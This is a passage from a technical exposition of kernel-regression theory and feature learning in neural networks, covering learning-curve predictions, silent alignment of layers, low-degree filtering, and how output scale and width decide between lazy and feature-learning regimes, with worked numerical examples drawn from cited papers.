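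Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, separate the effect of the random draw of features from that of the data. For m ≥ n and no ridge, the prediction averaged over draws of Gaussian features is exactly the infinite-width prediction, so the additional error at finite width is entirely variance between draws. A ridge suppresses this variance. With a ridge δ, the average prediction is close to that of the full kernel with a larger ridge. This larger ridge falls towards δ as m grows, so narrower models behave, on average, like more strongly regularised kernels.

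Choosing the best ridge for each model removes the peak. Simon, Karkada and colleagues prove from their formula that, for any target, the error at the best ridge never increases with more random features or more examples, so infinite width is optimal. Their measurements with random ReLU features on 256 CIFAR-10 images closely matched the predicted curves. The result concerns independent random features, so it does not imply that a wider trained network is always better.

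A polynomial example by Lavie and colleagues shows how the two descents differ in practice. When there are fewer polynomials than samples, the error depends sharply on their number. Far beyond the peak, almost any large number works, but the relative scaling of low and high degrees, which had no effect before the peak, now affects the error.

### How well the formula predicts errors on real data

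Canatar and colleagues computed eigenvalues and target coefficients numerically from whole datasets, used them to predict learning curves, and compared the predictions with the curves from actual kernel regression. The two agreed closely on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A two-layer network's tangent kernel had nearly the same eigenvalues on images of zeros and ones as on images of eights and nines, but the error fell faster for zeros and ones, whose labels had more of their power in the leading eigenfunctions.

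Simon, Dickens and colleagues found that the formula also matched trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The targets were eigenfunctions of simple domains and two-class image problems, so the evidence is limited to small tasks.

The formula is less convenient for forecasting, because it requires the population eigenvalues and the true target. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, show that the small eigenvalues of a kernel matrix converge slowly to their population values, and that extrapolating from one sample size can be misleading. They instead use generalised cross-validation, a method from 1978 that needs only the training data:

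estimated test error = training error / (average over i of δ/(δ + sᵢ²))²

This works because, in the theory, the training error is the test error multiplied by (δ/(nκ))², and the average in the denominator estimates δ/(nκ). The resulting estimate of the test error was accurate for residual image networks, both randomly initialised and pretrained, over a wide range of sample sizes and ridges. Error bounds based on the length of the weight vector failed the same test because the length divided by √n increased as the sample grew, while the actual error fell.

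Wei and colleagues also found that pretrained features generalise better than random ones because they align better with the target, even though their eigenvalues decay less favourably. Comparing the spectra alone would have wrongly ranked random features above pretrained ones.

Their experiments also show how well an output layer alone performs on pretrained features. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, linear regression on the last hidden layer misclassified 33.9% of test images. Regression with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights misclassified 19.0%, and fine-tuning the whole network 15.9%. On Flowers-102, with a ResNet-50, the same three methods misclassified 9.7%, 7.0% and 5.6%. Across their four tasks, the tangent kernel closed between 66% and 83% of the gap in error between output-layer regression and fine-tuning. The feature kernel and the tangent kernel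 therefore differ much more here than on the low-dimensional problems of Qadeer and colleagues.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, avoid computing the kernel matrix altogether. For kernels that do not change when all inputs rotate together, they approximate the eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials (polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution) in the data's principal components. If component j has variance γⱼ and appears with degree pⱼ, the eigenvalue is

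λ = c_k × γ₁^p₁ × γ₂^p₂ × …

where k is the total degree and the constant c_k comes from the kernel. A polynomial in high-variance directions therefore has a larger eigenvalue than one of the same degree in low-variance directions.

With this approximation, the data's covariance and a polynomial expansion of the target were enough to predict learning curves on CIFAR-5m (an enlarged, synthetic version of CIFAR-10), SVHN and ImageNet. The approximation fails if c_k falls too slowly with degree or the data are too far from Gaussian. For some kernels, including the ReLU tangent kernel, it also fails if the data have too few effective dimensions. It worked worse on MNIST and tabular data than on more complex images.

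Karkada and colleagues then trained three-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime. The networks learned the polynomials in the order of these kernel eigenvalues, but the training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), whereas under a fixed kernel it would be proportional to 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn, instead of a hundred times as long.

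### Why high-degree polynomials need so many examples

The sum of the learnabilities sets a hard limit in high dimensions. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the kernel is unchanged by rotations, all harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability. In d dimensions, there are about dᵏ/k! harmonics of degree k. For d = 100, there are 100 of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

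With 10,000 examples, the learnability of a degree-3 harmonic is therefore at most 10,000/171,600, or about 6%, even if all of the kernel's capacity goes to that degree. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that the error on a target of unit power is at least (1 − L)², where L is the target's learnability, so the error here is more than 0.88. This limit holds for any activation function, width or ridge, as long as the features' kernel remains rotationally symmetric.

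Canatar and colleagues describe the resulting learning curve as a series of stages. When n is of order dᵏ, regression has already learned the components of degree below k and is learning those of degree k. Components of higher degree act as noise, and their eigenvalues add to the effective ridge. Each stage can have its own peak in the error. With order dᵏ examples, regression on standard fixed features therefore learns only polynomials up to degree k. A single large gradient step on the hidden weights can overcome this limit for some targets, as discussed in a later section.

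Parity is an extreme case. Each input is a list of d signs, and the target is their product. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that, for odd d, any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples to reach an error of ε. For d = 31 and ε = 0.25, that is more than 500 million examples.

Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. If a few principal components carry most of the variance, then under the eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues, a quadratic function of those components can have a larger eigenvalue than a linear function of a low-variance one. The number of samples needed may then depend on a dimension far smaller than the number of pixels.

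### A mixture that fixed features cannot separate

*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple classification task on which the barrier limits fixed features but not trained ones. The data form four Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. Their centres differ only in the first two coordinates, where they form the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite clouds share a label. No linear boundary separates the classes, but a polynomial of degree 2, the product of two suitably chosen coordinates, does.

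When the number of examples is proportional to d, fixed features can use only the linear part of the data, which carries no information about these labels. Refinetti and colleagues find that random features and kernels need on the order of d² examples to do better than chance when the distance between the clouds stays fixed relative to their spread. With only order d examples, they can do better than chance only if that relative distance grows faster than d^(1/4).

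A network with four ReLU hidden units, trained in both layers on order d examples, comes close to the error of an ideal classifier that knows the centres. More hidden units speed up training but do not improve the final error. The random-feature model had many more units, so the network's advantage comes from training its hidden weights. The analysis assumes a fresh example at each training step and a very large d, so it compares scaling rates and does not give sample sizes for a particular dataset.

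### Alignment when the kernel can change

The theory above takes the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions as given. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, propose a measure of difficulty that applies equally to a kernel that training has changed. They start from a simplified problem in which one observes each target coefficient directly, with noise of variance τ. In regression, τ corresponds to σ²/n. After sorting the coefficients by eigenvalue, they define the effective span dimension as the smallest k for which

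(target power beyond the first k coefficients)/k ≤ τ

For targets with an effective span dimension of at most D, the lowest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee is proportional to Dτ. Suppose τ = 0.001 and the target spreads unit power evenly over one group of the earlier example. If it is the top group, the dimension is 10 and Dτ is 0.01. If it is the tail, the dimension is 503 and Dτ is about 0.50. A measure based only on the eigenvalues would be the same for both targets. The simplified problem leaves out the error from seeing only n inputs, which Huang and colleagues treat separately.

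They also prove that training can reduce this dimension in a model where the eigenfunctions are fixed but each has a trainable scale and output weight. Gradient flow adjusts both, and the scales can grow for the eigenfunctions that the target uses, which moves those eigenfunctions forward in the order. A kernel can therefore improve without new eigenfunctions, although in a real network the eigenfunctions usually change too.

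*On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and bounds the error for a finite sample by comparing the kernel matrix with that of an idealised training set of the same size. The bound is small when the target lies along eigenvectors that can be estimated accurately from the sample, with large eigenvalues that are well separated from neighbouring ones. Since the idealised matrix is unknown in practice, the bound is more useful for explaining the error than for predicting it.

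Liu and colleagues also argue that training error is a poor guide to generalisation, because any kernel matrix without zero eigenvalues can fit any labels almost perfectly. This is compatible with the success of generalised cross-validation, which divides the training error by a quantity that also tends to zero as the ridge shrinks. The ratio still depends on how the labels align with the eigenvectors, so it can be informative in this limit even though the raw training error is not. They also claim that a ridge has little effect on generalisation, but this does not hold near the double-descent peak, where a ridge removes most of the error.

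In large networks, computing the tangent kernel's eigenvalues is usually too expensive. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, instead measure where in the spectrum learning is taking place. For the squared loss, their spectral position is

rᵀΘr/(|r|² × sum of Θ's eigenvalues)

This measure is close to 1 when the loss falls mainly along one dominant eigenvector and close to 0 when it falls mainly along weak ones. Computing it requires only the gradients for individual examples. In the previous section's three-direction example, with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, it starts at 0.33 and falls to 0.02 at t = 1 and 0.009 at t = 10. We should therefore expect it to decline even when the kernel is fixed.

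Nikolaou and colleagues observed such a decline in Llama 2 language models they trained on short stories, and in models that predict the next pixel of an image. Larger models reached lower spectral positions and lower losses. This fits the idea that larger models learn from weaker directions, but the correlation alone does not show that learning from them causes the lower loss. Experiments with linear probes point to a role for feature learning. As the spectral position fell, networks that could change their features had growing gradients and kept improving, while models with frozen features stalled.

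## How output weights steer the hidden features

When every layer trains, the residuals that drive the output weights also drive the hidden weights, after multiplication by the output weights. For a two-layer network under gradient flow on the squared loss,

daⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼ Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ

If unit j has a positive output weight, its hidden weights move towards inputs whose predictions are too low and away from inputs whose predictions are too high. A negative output weight reverses both movements. The hidden weights move faster when the output weight is larger, and the output weight moves faster when the feature is larger.

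In the two-unit network from the first section, the first unit's hidden weights move at the rate x₁ − x₂ = (1, 2), and the second unit's at the rate −x₁ = −(2, 1), so the first unit's response to x₁ grows while the second's shrinks. Both changes raise the prediction for x₁ because the first unit's output weight is positive and the second's is negative.

### A quantity that training conserves

For linear and ReLU units, σ′(z)z = σ(z). Multiplying the first equation by aⱼ therefore gives the same right-hand side as taking the inner product of the second with wⱼ, so aⱼ² and |wⱼ|² change at the same rate and their difference stays constant throughout training. In the example, both squares grow at rate 2 for the first unit and shrink at rate 2 for the second. If a unit's output weight starts at least as large in magnitude as its hidden weight vector, the output weight therefore never changes sign.

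A linear network obeys a stronger law. Its prediction is f(x) = b·x, where b = Wᵀa. Let the loss be an average over examples, let M be the average of xxᵀ, and let c be the average of yx, the correlation between inputs and targets. Then

da/dt = W(c − Mb)

dW/dt = a(c − Mb)ᵀ

The vector c − Mb is the correlation between the inputs and the residual. These equations keep the whole matrix aaᵀ − WWᵀ constant, a fact that Atanasov and colleagues trace to a 1998 paper by Kenji Fukumizu. Theorists call this matrix the imbalance between the layers.

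If all weights start small, the imbalance stays close to zero. For every pair of units, wⱼ·wₖ then nearly equals aⱼaₖ, which is possible only if all the hidden weight vectors lie close to a single line. So W ≈ auᵀ for some unit vector u, and every hidden unit responds to the same input direction with a strength equal to its output weight. The first phase of training, rather than the conservation law, determines u.

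### Early training as a power iteration

While the weights are small, b is negligible because it is a product of two small quantities, and the residual correlation stays close to c. Write c = sβ, where β is a unit vector and s is the strength of the correlation, and let h = Wβ be the list of hidden responses to the input β. The equations reduce to

da/dt = sh

dh/dt = sa

The sum a + h grows as exp(st) and the difference a − h shrinks as exp(−st), while the rest of W does not change. In discrete steps of size η, each step multiplies the sum by 1 + ηs and the difference by 1 − ηs. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix in the same way, by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix.

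If a and h start perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between them at time t is tanh(2st). It is 0.76 at st = 0.5, 0.96 at st = 1 and 0.999 at st = 2, whatever the starting size of the weights. The network therefore reaches high layer alignment in a time of order 1/s.

The kernels change too. Under the same starting conditions, the squared hidden response along β has grown 27-fold by st = 2 and about 200-fold by st = 3, while responses to perpendicular inputs stay at their starting size. The feature kernel therefore comes to depend almost entirely on one input direction. The tangent kernel changes less because its uniform part, |a|²x·x′, grows equally fast. It approaches a multiple of

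(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′

which gives β only twice the weight of any other direction. For a linear network with L layers of weights, Atanasov and colleagues find a ratio of L to 1.

### How a single component grows

The later phase is easiest to follow with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Suppose that the input has a mean square of 1 and the target is s times the input. The prediction is then p times the input, where p = aw, and

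dp/dt = (a² + w²)(s − p)

If a and w start equal, conservation keeps them equal, so a² + w² = 2p and

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

The factor 2p is the tangent kernel, which grows with the prediction itself. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = s/(1 + (s/p₀ − 1)exp(−2st))

It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/p₀ − 1)/(2s). With p₀ = 0.0001, this time is about 2.48 for s = 2 and 4.61 for s = 1.

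| Time | Share of target fitted, s = 2 | Share of target fitted, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 89% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 23% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% |

With fixed features, the share fitted by a given time does not depend on the size of the target, so the last two columns would be identical. When both layers train, the network also learns a component faster if it correlates more strongly with the target. When the stronger component is half fitted, the weaker one is only 1.4% fitted.

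A smaller p₀ lengthens the initial plateau but does not slow the rise that follows. Reducing p₀ a hundredfold delays the halfway point by 2.3 for s = 1 and by 1.15 for s = 2, while the time from 10% to 90% stays at 2.2 for s = 1 and 1.1 for s = 2.

### Silent alignment

Suppose that s = 1 and a and h start perpendicular, each with a squared length of 0.0001. At t = 1, the cosine between a and h is 0.96, but the prediction has reached only about 0.04% of the target. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel takes its final shape while the loss has barely changed, and afterwards only grows in size.

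This order of events lets one describe the trained network with a single kernel. As before, predictions change at the rate Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ)rᵢ(t), but the tangent kernel Θₜ now depends on time. While Θₜ is changing shape, it is too small to move the prediction much. Later it equals g(t)Θ∞(x, x′), where g is a growing number and Θ∞ is the final kernel. Adding up the changes over time gives

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ Θ∞(x, xᵢ)cᵢ, where cᵢ is the integral of g(t)rᵢ(t)

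Since the network fits the training targets, the coefficients must be Θ∞⁻¹y, as in ordinary kernel regression. A network can therefore learn features and still end up as a kernel method, with a kernel that depends on the data.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They whitened the images, using a linear transformation to remove correlations between pixels and give all directions equal variance. The kernel's alignment with the target settled at around t = 50, before the loss and the size of the kernel began to change at around t = 300. Regression with the final tangent kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A wide residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, behaved similarly.

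Whitening matters because it makes the hidden weights first align with the same direction as the correct linear map. Without whitening, two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1 and the target y = x₁ + x₂ give an input–target correlation of (4, 1), so the hidden weights first align with a direction 14° from the first axis. The correct linear map is (1, 1), at 45°. Once the network has fitted most of the x₁ part, the remaining correlation lies mainly along x₂, and the hidden weights have to turn by about 31° while the loss is falling. The kernel then changes shape at the same time as the predictions, so it no longer factors out of the sum over time.

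A linear network ends at the kernel-regression solution for its final kernel, whether or not silent alignment occurred, because training the network and kernel regression both give the minimum-norm exact fit. Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee. Atanasov and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images whitened to varying degrees. The less they whitened the images, the more the network's function departed from regression with the final kernel. Even on unwhitened images, the final kernel predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial kernel did.

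Depth also weakens the separation in time between alignment and the fall in loss. Shrinking the starting weights tenfold adds a fixed delay before the loss falls in a network with two layers of weights, but makes the delay ten times as long in a network with three, where alignment slows by the same factor. In simulations by Atanasov and colleagues, alignment still came first in deeper linear networks, but smaller starting weights did not widen the gap relative to the total time.

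### Many directions at once

In a network with several outputs, a correlation matrix replaces the vector c, and the matrix's singular values are the strengths of the separate directions. Silent alignment requires the slowest direction to align before the network starts to fit the fastest one. Atanasov and colleagues express this as the condition that 1/s_min must be much smaller than ln(s_max/p₀)/s_max, where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest strengths. For strengths 2 and 1 and p₀ = 0.0001, the two sides are 1 and about 5. A wide range of strengths can violate the condition even with whitened data.

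Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, follow the whole process when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. They assume whitened inputs and fewer hidden units than inputs. The output weights start at zero, and the hidden weights start as random perpendicular vectors of squared length 2ρ. As ρ tends to zero, two timescales emerge:

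- At times of order 1, the network's singular directions turn towards those of the correlation matrix, while its singular values and the loss stay at their initial levels.
- At times of order log(1/ρ), the singular values emerge, largest first. A direction of strength s appears at about log(1/ρ)/(2s), in agreement with the scalar formula.

For ρ = 10⁻⁸, directions of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 would appear at about t = 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. In a network of fixed size, the loss falls in steps. Training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but some changes to the weights would still lower the loss, until the next direction has grown large enough to reduce the loss noticeably. In the high-dimensional limit, the steps merge into a smooth front that moves down the spectrum.

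Early stopping therefore filters directions much more sharply than it does with fixed features. In the limit of small ρ, the network has learned each direction either completely or not at all when training stops, whereas with fixed features it has fitted every direction partially. Width also limits what the network can learn, because a network with m hidden units can learn at most the m strongest directions.

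Closely spaced strengths slow the alignment. In a network of fixed size, the squared error in the k leading directions falls at least as fast as exp(−2(sₖ − sₖ₊₁)t). When the strengths form a continuous band with no gap at the cutoff, Martin and colleagues can guarantee only a decay of order 1/t.

They also argue that early alignment should not require whitened inputs, since the input covariance drops out of the equations when the weights are very small, but their proofs need whitening. Without it, the order in which the network learns directions may depend on the path of training. The analysis concerns how the network fits its training data. Learning the strongest correlations first would help generalisation only if those correlations reflect signal rather than sampling noise.

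### Alignment late in training and across several layers

Layers can also align without small initial weights. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018), Ji and Telgarsky study linear networks with one output, trained on two linearly separable classes. They assume that the initial loss is no higher than the loss from always predicting zero, and that the initial gradient is not zero. As training continues, each layer's weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix, and neighbouring layers approach perfect alignment. The initial scale does not matter in the end because the conservation law keeps the imbalance fixed while, with the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound, so the imbalance becomes negligible relative to the weights.

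Alignment is harder to maintain in networks with several outputs. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues, 2020) studies linear networks with at least three square layers and the squared loss. Such a network can start aligned and stay aligned until it fits the data exactly if and only if the principal components of the inputs are also singular directions of the input–output correlation. Networks that reproduce their own inputs satisfy this condition, but multi-class classification generally does not. For networks with one output, an initialisation that stays aligned always exists.

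Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove that layers with a restricted structure, such as convolutions, cannot align when training examples far outnumber the structure's free parameters. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so its matrix cannot have arbitrary singular vectors.

Deeper layers can change faster than earlier ones. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate that one gradient step in a very wide network adds a target-aligned rank-one term to every hidden layer's feature kernel, with relative sizes of 1, 5 and 14 in the first three layers.

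### ReLU units align with different examples

In a ReLU network, each unit receives a gradient only from the examples on which it is active. When the weights are small, the residuals are close to the targets, so

dwⱼ/dt ≈ aⱼ × (sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples on which unit j is active)

The units can therefore turn in different directions. Suppose there are two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with target 1 and x₂ = (0, 1) with target −1, and each unit's output weight has the same size as its hidden weight vector.

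For a unit that starts active on both examples, the sign of the output weight determines which example it comes to represent. If the output weight is positive, the unit's hidden weights move along (1, −1) until its response to x₂ falls to zero. After that, only x₁ affects the unit, and its hidden weights turn towards (1, 0). With a negative output weight, they turn towards (0, 1) instead. The two groups of units then grow separately, each following the S-shaped curve of the scalar case.

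If a unit with a positive output weight starts active only on x₂, its response shrinks to zero. It is then inactive on both examples and receives no further gradient. As in the linear case, these changes of direction take order-one time however small the initial weights are, but the loss starts to fall later when the initial weights are smaller.

Martin and colleagues cite Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) and Boursier and Flammarion (2025) on this early alignment in ReLU networks.

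### Low-degree filtering

Linear correlation cannot guide the hidden weights if it is zero, as it is when the target is the product of two independent, centred inputs. A smooth activation function provides a further signal. For small weights, σ′(w·x) is approximately σ′(0) + σ″(0)w·x, which gives

dwⱼ/dt ≈ aⱼ[σ′(0)c + σ″(0)Qwⱼ], where Q is the average of y xxᵀ

The second term is also a power iteration, with the matrix Q. For a unit vector v, vᵀQv is the average of y(v·x)². If the target has mean zero, this measures how (v·x)² covaries with the target. For standard normal inputs and y = x₁x₂, Q has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1)/√2, eigenvalue −1 along (1, −1)/√2, and zero in every direction perpendicular to both. If σ″(0) is positive, units with positive output weights turn towards (1, 1)/√2 and units with negative output weights turn towards (1, −1)/√2. The output layer can then build x₁x₂ from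 the difference between the squared projections of x onto these two directions.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to deep networks. It takes a limit in which all starting weights are very small, and much smaller in each layer than in the one before. The layers then learn one after another, starting from the input, and the units within a layer do not influence each other. The later layers contribute only a random coefficient for each unit, which sets how fast it learns and with what sign. The labels and the current features determine the directions the units learn.

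Dandi and colleagues turn this limit into an algorithm without backpropagation. For each layer, it

1. computes Q from the current features,
2. keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, along with the direction of linear correlation, and
3. passes these projections through random weights and a nonlinearity to produce the next layer's features.

The last step is to fit an output layer. A direction becomes learnable once its true correlation with the target exceeds the sampling noise in Q. This noise falls as the number of examples grows.

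The layerwise method suggests when depth helps. In one model, the target depends on a quadratic function of about √d hidden variables, each of which is itself quadratic in the d inputs. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than chance, whereas the layerwise method needs more than order d^2.5. For d = 100, ignoring constants, d⁴ is 100 million and d^2.5 is 100,000. This reduction requires each stage to be detectable through a low-degree correlation, so it does not extend to every target that a deep network can represent.

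On CIFAR-10, with the classes grouped into animals and vehicles, the algorithm had lower error than regression on random features. It matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps, but gradient descent did better when trained longer on more data. Individual directions became stable close to the sample sizes the theory predicts.

Dandi and colleagues compared the features themselves by measuring the overlap between the leading directions that gradient descent learned and those that the algorithm selected. When they trained a network one layer at a time, each layer's overlap rose while that layer was training. The overlaps no longer rose in such distinct stages when they trained all layers together. The theory therefore describes the first stage of layerwise training better than it describes ordinary joint training, in which later layers keep changing the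 gradients that reach earlier ones.

### Weak alignment in larger networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured layer alignment in a VGG-16 image classifier, a UNet image generator, an LSTM speech recogniser and a Transformer language model. Alignment here is the absolute cosine between the leading output singular vectors of one weight matrix and the matching input singular vectors of the next, averaged over the top ten pairs. A value of 1 means perfect alignment, while random vectors in 512 dimensions would give about 0.035.

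None of the four networks was aligned at the start of training. A small amount of alignment appeared among the leading directions soon afterwards, then became more diffuse. Yunis found no clear trend across depth or architectures. The most visible pattern in the Transformer came from pairs of query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them. Results in all four networks more closely matched another prediction of the linear theory, that the largest singular values grow disproportionately fast.

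The measure may miss some alignment because, with a nonlinearity between two layers, a signal can pass efficiently from one to the other even when the singular vectors of their weights do not match. Yunis suggests measuring alignment after the activation function, on particular examples. Most of the pairs also consist of two hidden layers, so the results give little evidence about the output layer.

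Some exceptions fit the linear theory. Alignment was slightly stronger in a fully connected network with smaller starting weights, and it was also strong in the Transformer with the heaviest weight decay. In a two-layer linear network under gradient flow, a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights makes the imbalance between the layers decay as exp(−2λt), so they move towards alignment even when the starting weights are large. This is only a possible explanation for the Transformer result, because Yunis's Transformer was nonlinear and trained with a different optimiser.

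In the Pythia language models, alignment scores were higher at 2.8 billion parameters than at 160 million. Yunis suggests that this may partly reflect lower noise, since random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions.

Alignment also depended on the labels. Yunis trained fully connected networks without weight decay, on either true or random labels, until they fitted the training data perfectly. The middle layers became aligned and stayed aligned when the labels were true, but with random labels the alignment appeared early and then faded. VGG and LSTM networks showed a similar but weaker contrast.

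## What decides whether features change: scale, learning rates and width

Small starting weights put a network in the feature-learning regime. The width, the learning rates and the output multiplier (the constant γ in f(x) = γ a·φ(x)) can also move a network into or out of that regime.

### A learning speed with two terms

Xu and Ziyin solve a two-layer linear network exactly, at any width and from any starting weights, for inputs that all lie along one line. Scale the inputs so that their mean square is 1, and let h be the list of the m hidden responses to an input of size 1. The network's prediction is p = γ a·h times the input, and the best fit to the data is some number s times the input. If both layers have learning rate η, gradient flow gives

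d(a + h)/dt = ηγ(s − p)(a + h)

d(a − h)/dt = −ηγ(s − p)(a − h)

This is the power iteration of the previous section, except that growth now slows as p approaches s. |a + h| grows by the same factor as |a − h| shrinks, so their product stays constant.

The prediction follows dp/dt = Θ(s − p), where Θ = ηγ²(|a|² + |h|²) is the tangent kernel with the learning rate included. Writing a₀ and h₀ for the starting values, the constant product implies

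Θ² = (2ηγp)² + (ηγ²|a₀ + h₀||a₀ − h₀|)²

At the end of training, p equals s and the right-hand side equals Xu and Ziyin's squared learning speed, up to a constant factor. The first term, which they call the contribution of feature learning, depends on the size of the target and on both layers' learning rates (if these differ, their product replaces η²). The second term, the contribution of kernel learning, depends on the starting weights and grows with the width.

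For independent random starting weights of variance σ², the kernel term is close to the square of the starting kernel, 2ηγ²mσ². The ratio of the two contributions, before squaring, is therefore

R = γmσ²/s

During training, the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/R²), and the cosine between a and h rises from about zero to 1/√(1 + R²). The table uses m = 10,000 and σ = s = 1.

| Output multiplier γ | R | Growth of the tangent kernel | Final cosine |
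|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10-fold | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 (1/m) | 1 | 41% | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 (1/√m) | 100 | 0.005% | 0.01 |

The cosine vanishes with width in the kernel regime because the prediction equals γ|a||h| times the cosine. With γ = 1/√m and σ = 1, |a||h| is about m, so a cosine of s/√m is enough to fit the target. With γ = 1/m, the same lengths require a cosine of s, so the layers have to align or grow by an amount that does not shrink with width.

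Xu and Ziyin checked this in simulations at width 10,000 with standard normal starting weights. They trained a linear network on one example with input 1 and target 2. For this case, the formula gives a final cosine of 0.02 with γ = 1/√m and 0.89 with γ = 1/m, and the simulation followed the exact solution. ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and swish networks, fitted to 100 noisy points on the line y = 2x, gave qualitatively similar results.

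A shared learning rate cancels out of R, so under gradient flow it changes the speed of training but not the regime. The suitable rate still depends on how the kernel scales with width. With γ = 1/m, the starting kernel is of order η/m, so a wide network barely trains unless η grows in proportion to m. If the kernel grows with width instead, discrete steps become unstable. Large discrete steps can also change the regime. In one simulation, a learning rate 15 times higher took the network out of the kernel regime.

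Xu and Ziyin conclude that a suitable combination of multiplier and learning rate can put any initialisation scheme in the feature-learning regime. They tested this with two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. In three kernel-regime settings, the weights' relative movement fell with width m as m^(−0.47), m^(−1.08) and m^(−1.93), close to the predicted exponents of −0.5, −1 and −2.

### Alignment, disalignment and rescaling

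A linear network can correct its prediction by changing the lengths of its layers or the angle between them. The next table shows three initialisations for the same target, s = 1, with γ = 1 and layers of equal length.

| Mechanism | Starting prediction | Cosine, start to end | Squared length of each layer, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 0 to 0.71 | 1 to 1.41 |
| Disalignment | 3.6 | 0.90 to 0.50 | 4 to 2.01 |
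| Rescaling | 0.25 | 1 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |

A network that starts with unrelated layers learns mainly by aligning them. If the layers start out long and nearly parallel, the prediction is too large, and gradient flow reduces it by shortening the layers and rotating them away from each other. Exactly parallel layers stay parallel, so only their lengths change. Xu and Ziyin prove that the cosine of the angle between the layers either only rises or only falls during training. The layers shorten while the cosine moves towards zero and lengthen while it moves away from zero, so if the initial prediction has the wrong sign, the layers first shorten and then lengthen.

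Alignment is expected to be preferable because aligned layers can make the same prediction with smaller weights. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, alignment between neighbouring layers rose during training, but it stopped rising when the starting weights were large.

Xu and Ziyin also multiplied all the starting weights of a ResNet-18 by a common factor and trained each version on CIFAR-10. All versions reached 100% training accuracy, but larger factors led to lower test accuracy and a larger final total weight norm. Xu and Ziyin attribute this to disalignment. The evidence is indirect because they did not measure the angles in this network, and weights that start larger may well end larger for other reasons. ResNet-18 also uses batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of scale in most layers' weights but makes larger weights change direction more slowly.

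### The output multiplier in deep networks

Geiger and colleagues varied the output multiplier over eleven orders of magnitude. They write this multiplier as α/√m, so their control parameter α√m equals γm, which is R when σ and s are 1. Their main experiments used networks with three hidden layers and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images (pictures of clothing) divided into two classes. The test-error curves for different widths were shifted relative to each other when plotted against α, but they coincided when plotted against α√m with the error axis rescaled.

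A heuristic argument explains why the same product, α√m, matters in deep networks. Geiger and colleagues divide the loss by α², so a lazy network fits its data in a time of order 1 for any multiplier α. The hidden activations initially move at a rate of order 1/(α√m). If α√m is large, training ends before they have moved far. If it is small, the activations and output weights change substantially by time α√m, but the network's output is still too small to fit the data, so the weights must keep growing, and the kernel grows with them.

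The argument predicts that the kernel of a network with L hidden layers grows by a factor of (α√m)^(−2L/(L+1)) when α√m is small. The predicted exponent is −1 for one hidden layer, which agrees with the exact solution, and −1.5 for three, where Geiger and colleagues measured about −1.3.

At a fixed α, widening a network raises α√m and eventually makes the network lazy. This explains an earlier observation that the averaged prediction of several networks was most accurate at a finite width. Staying in the same regime while widening requires reducing α in proportion to 1/√m.

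The regime can also affect how quickly test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. Geiger and colleagues cite a companion study of a convolutional network on MNIST, in which test error fell as n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and n^(−1/2) in the feature-learning regime. Ten times as many examples would divide the error by about 2.2 and 3.2, respectively. Their fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, so these exponents may not carry over to other architectures.

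### Unequal layers

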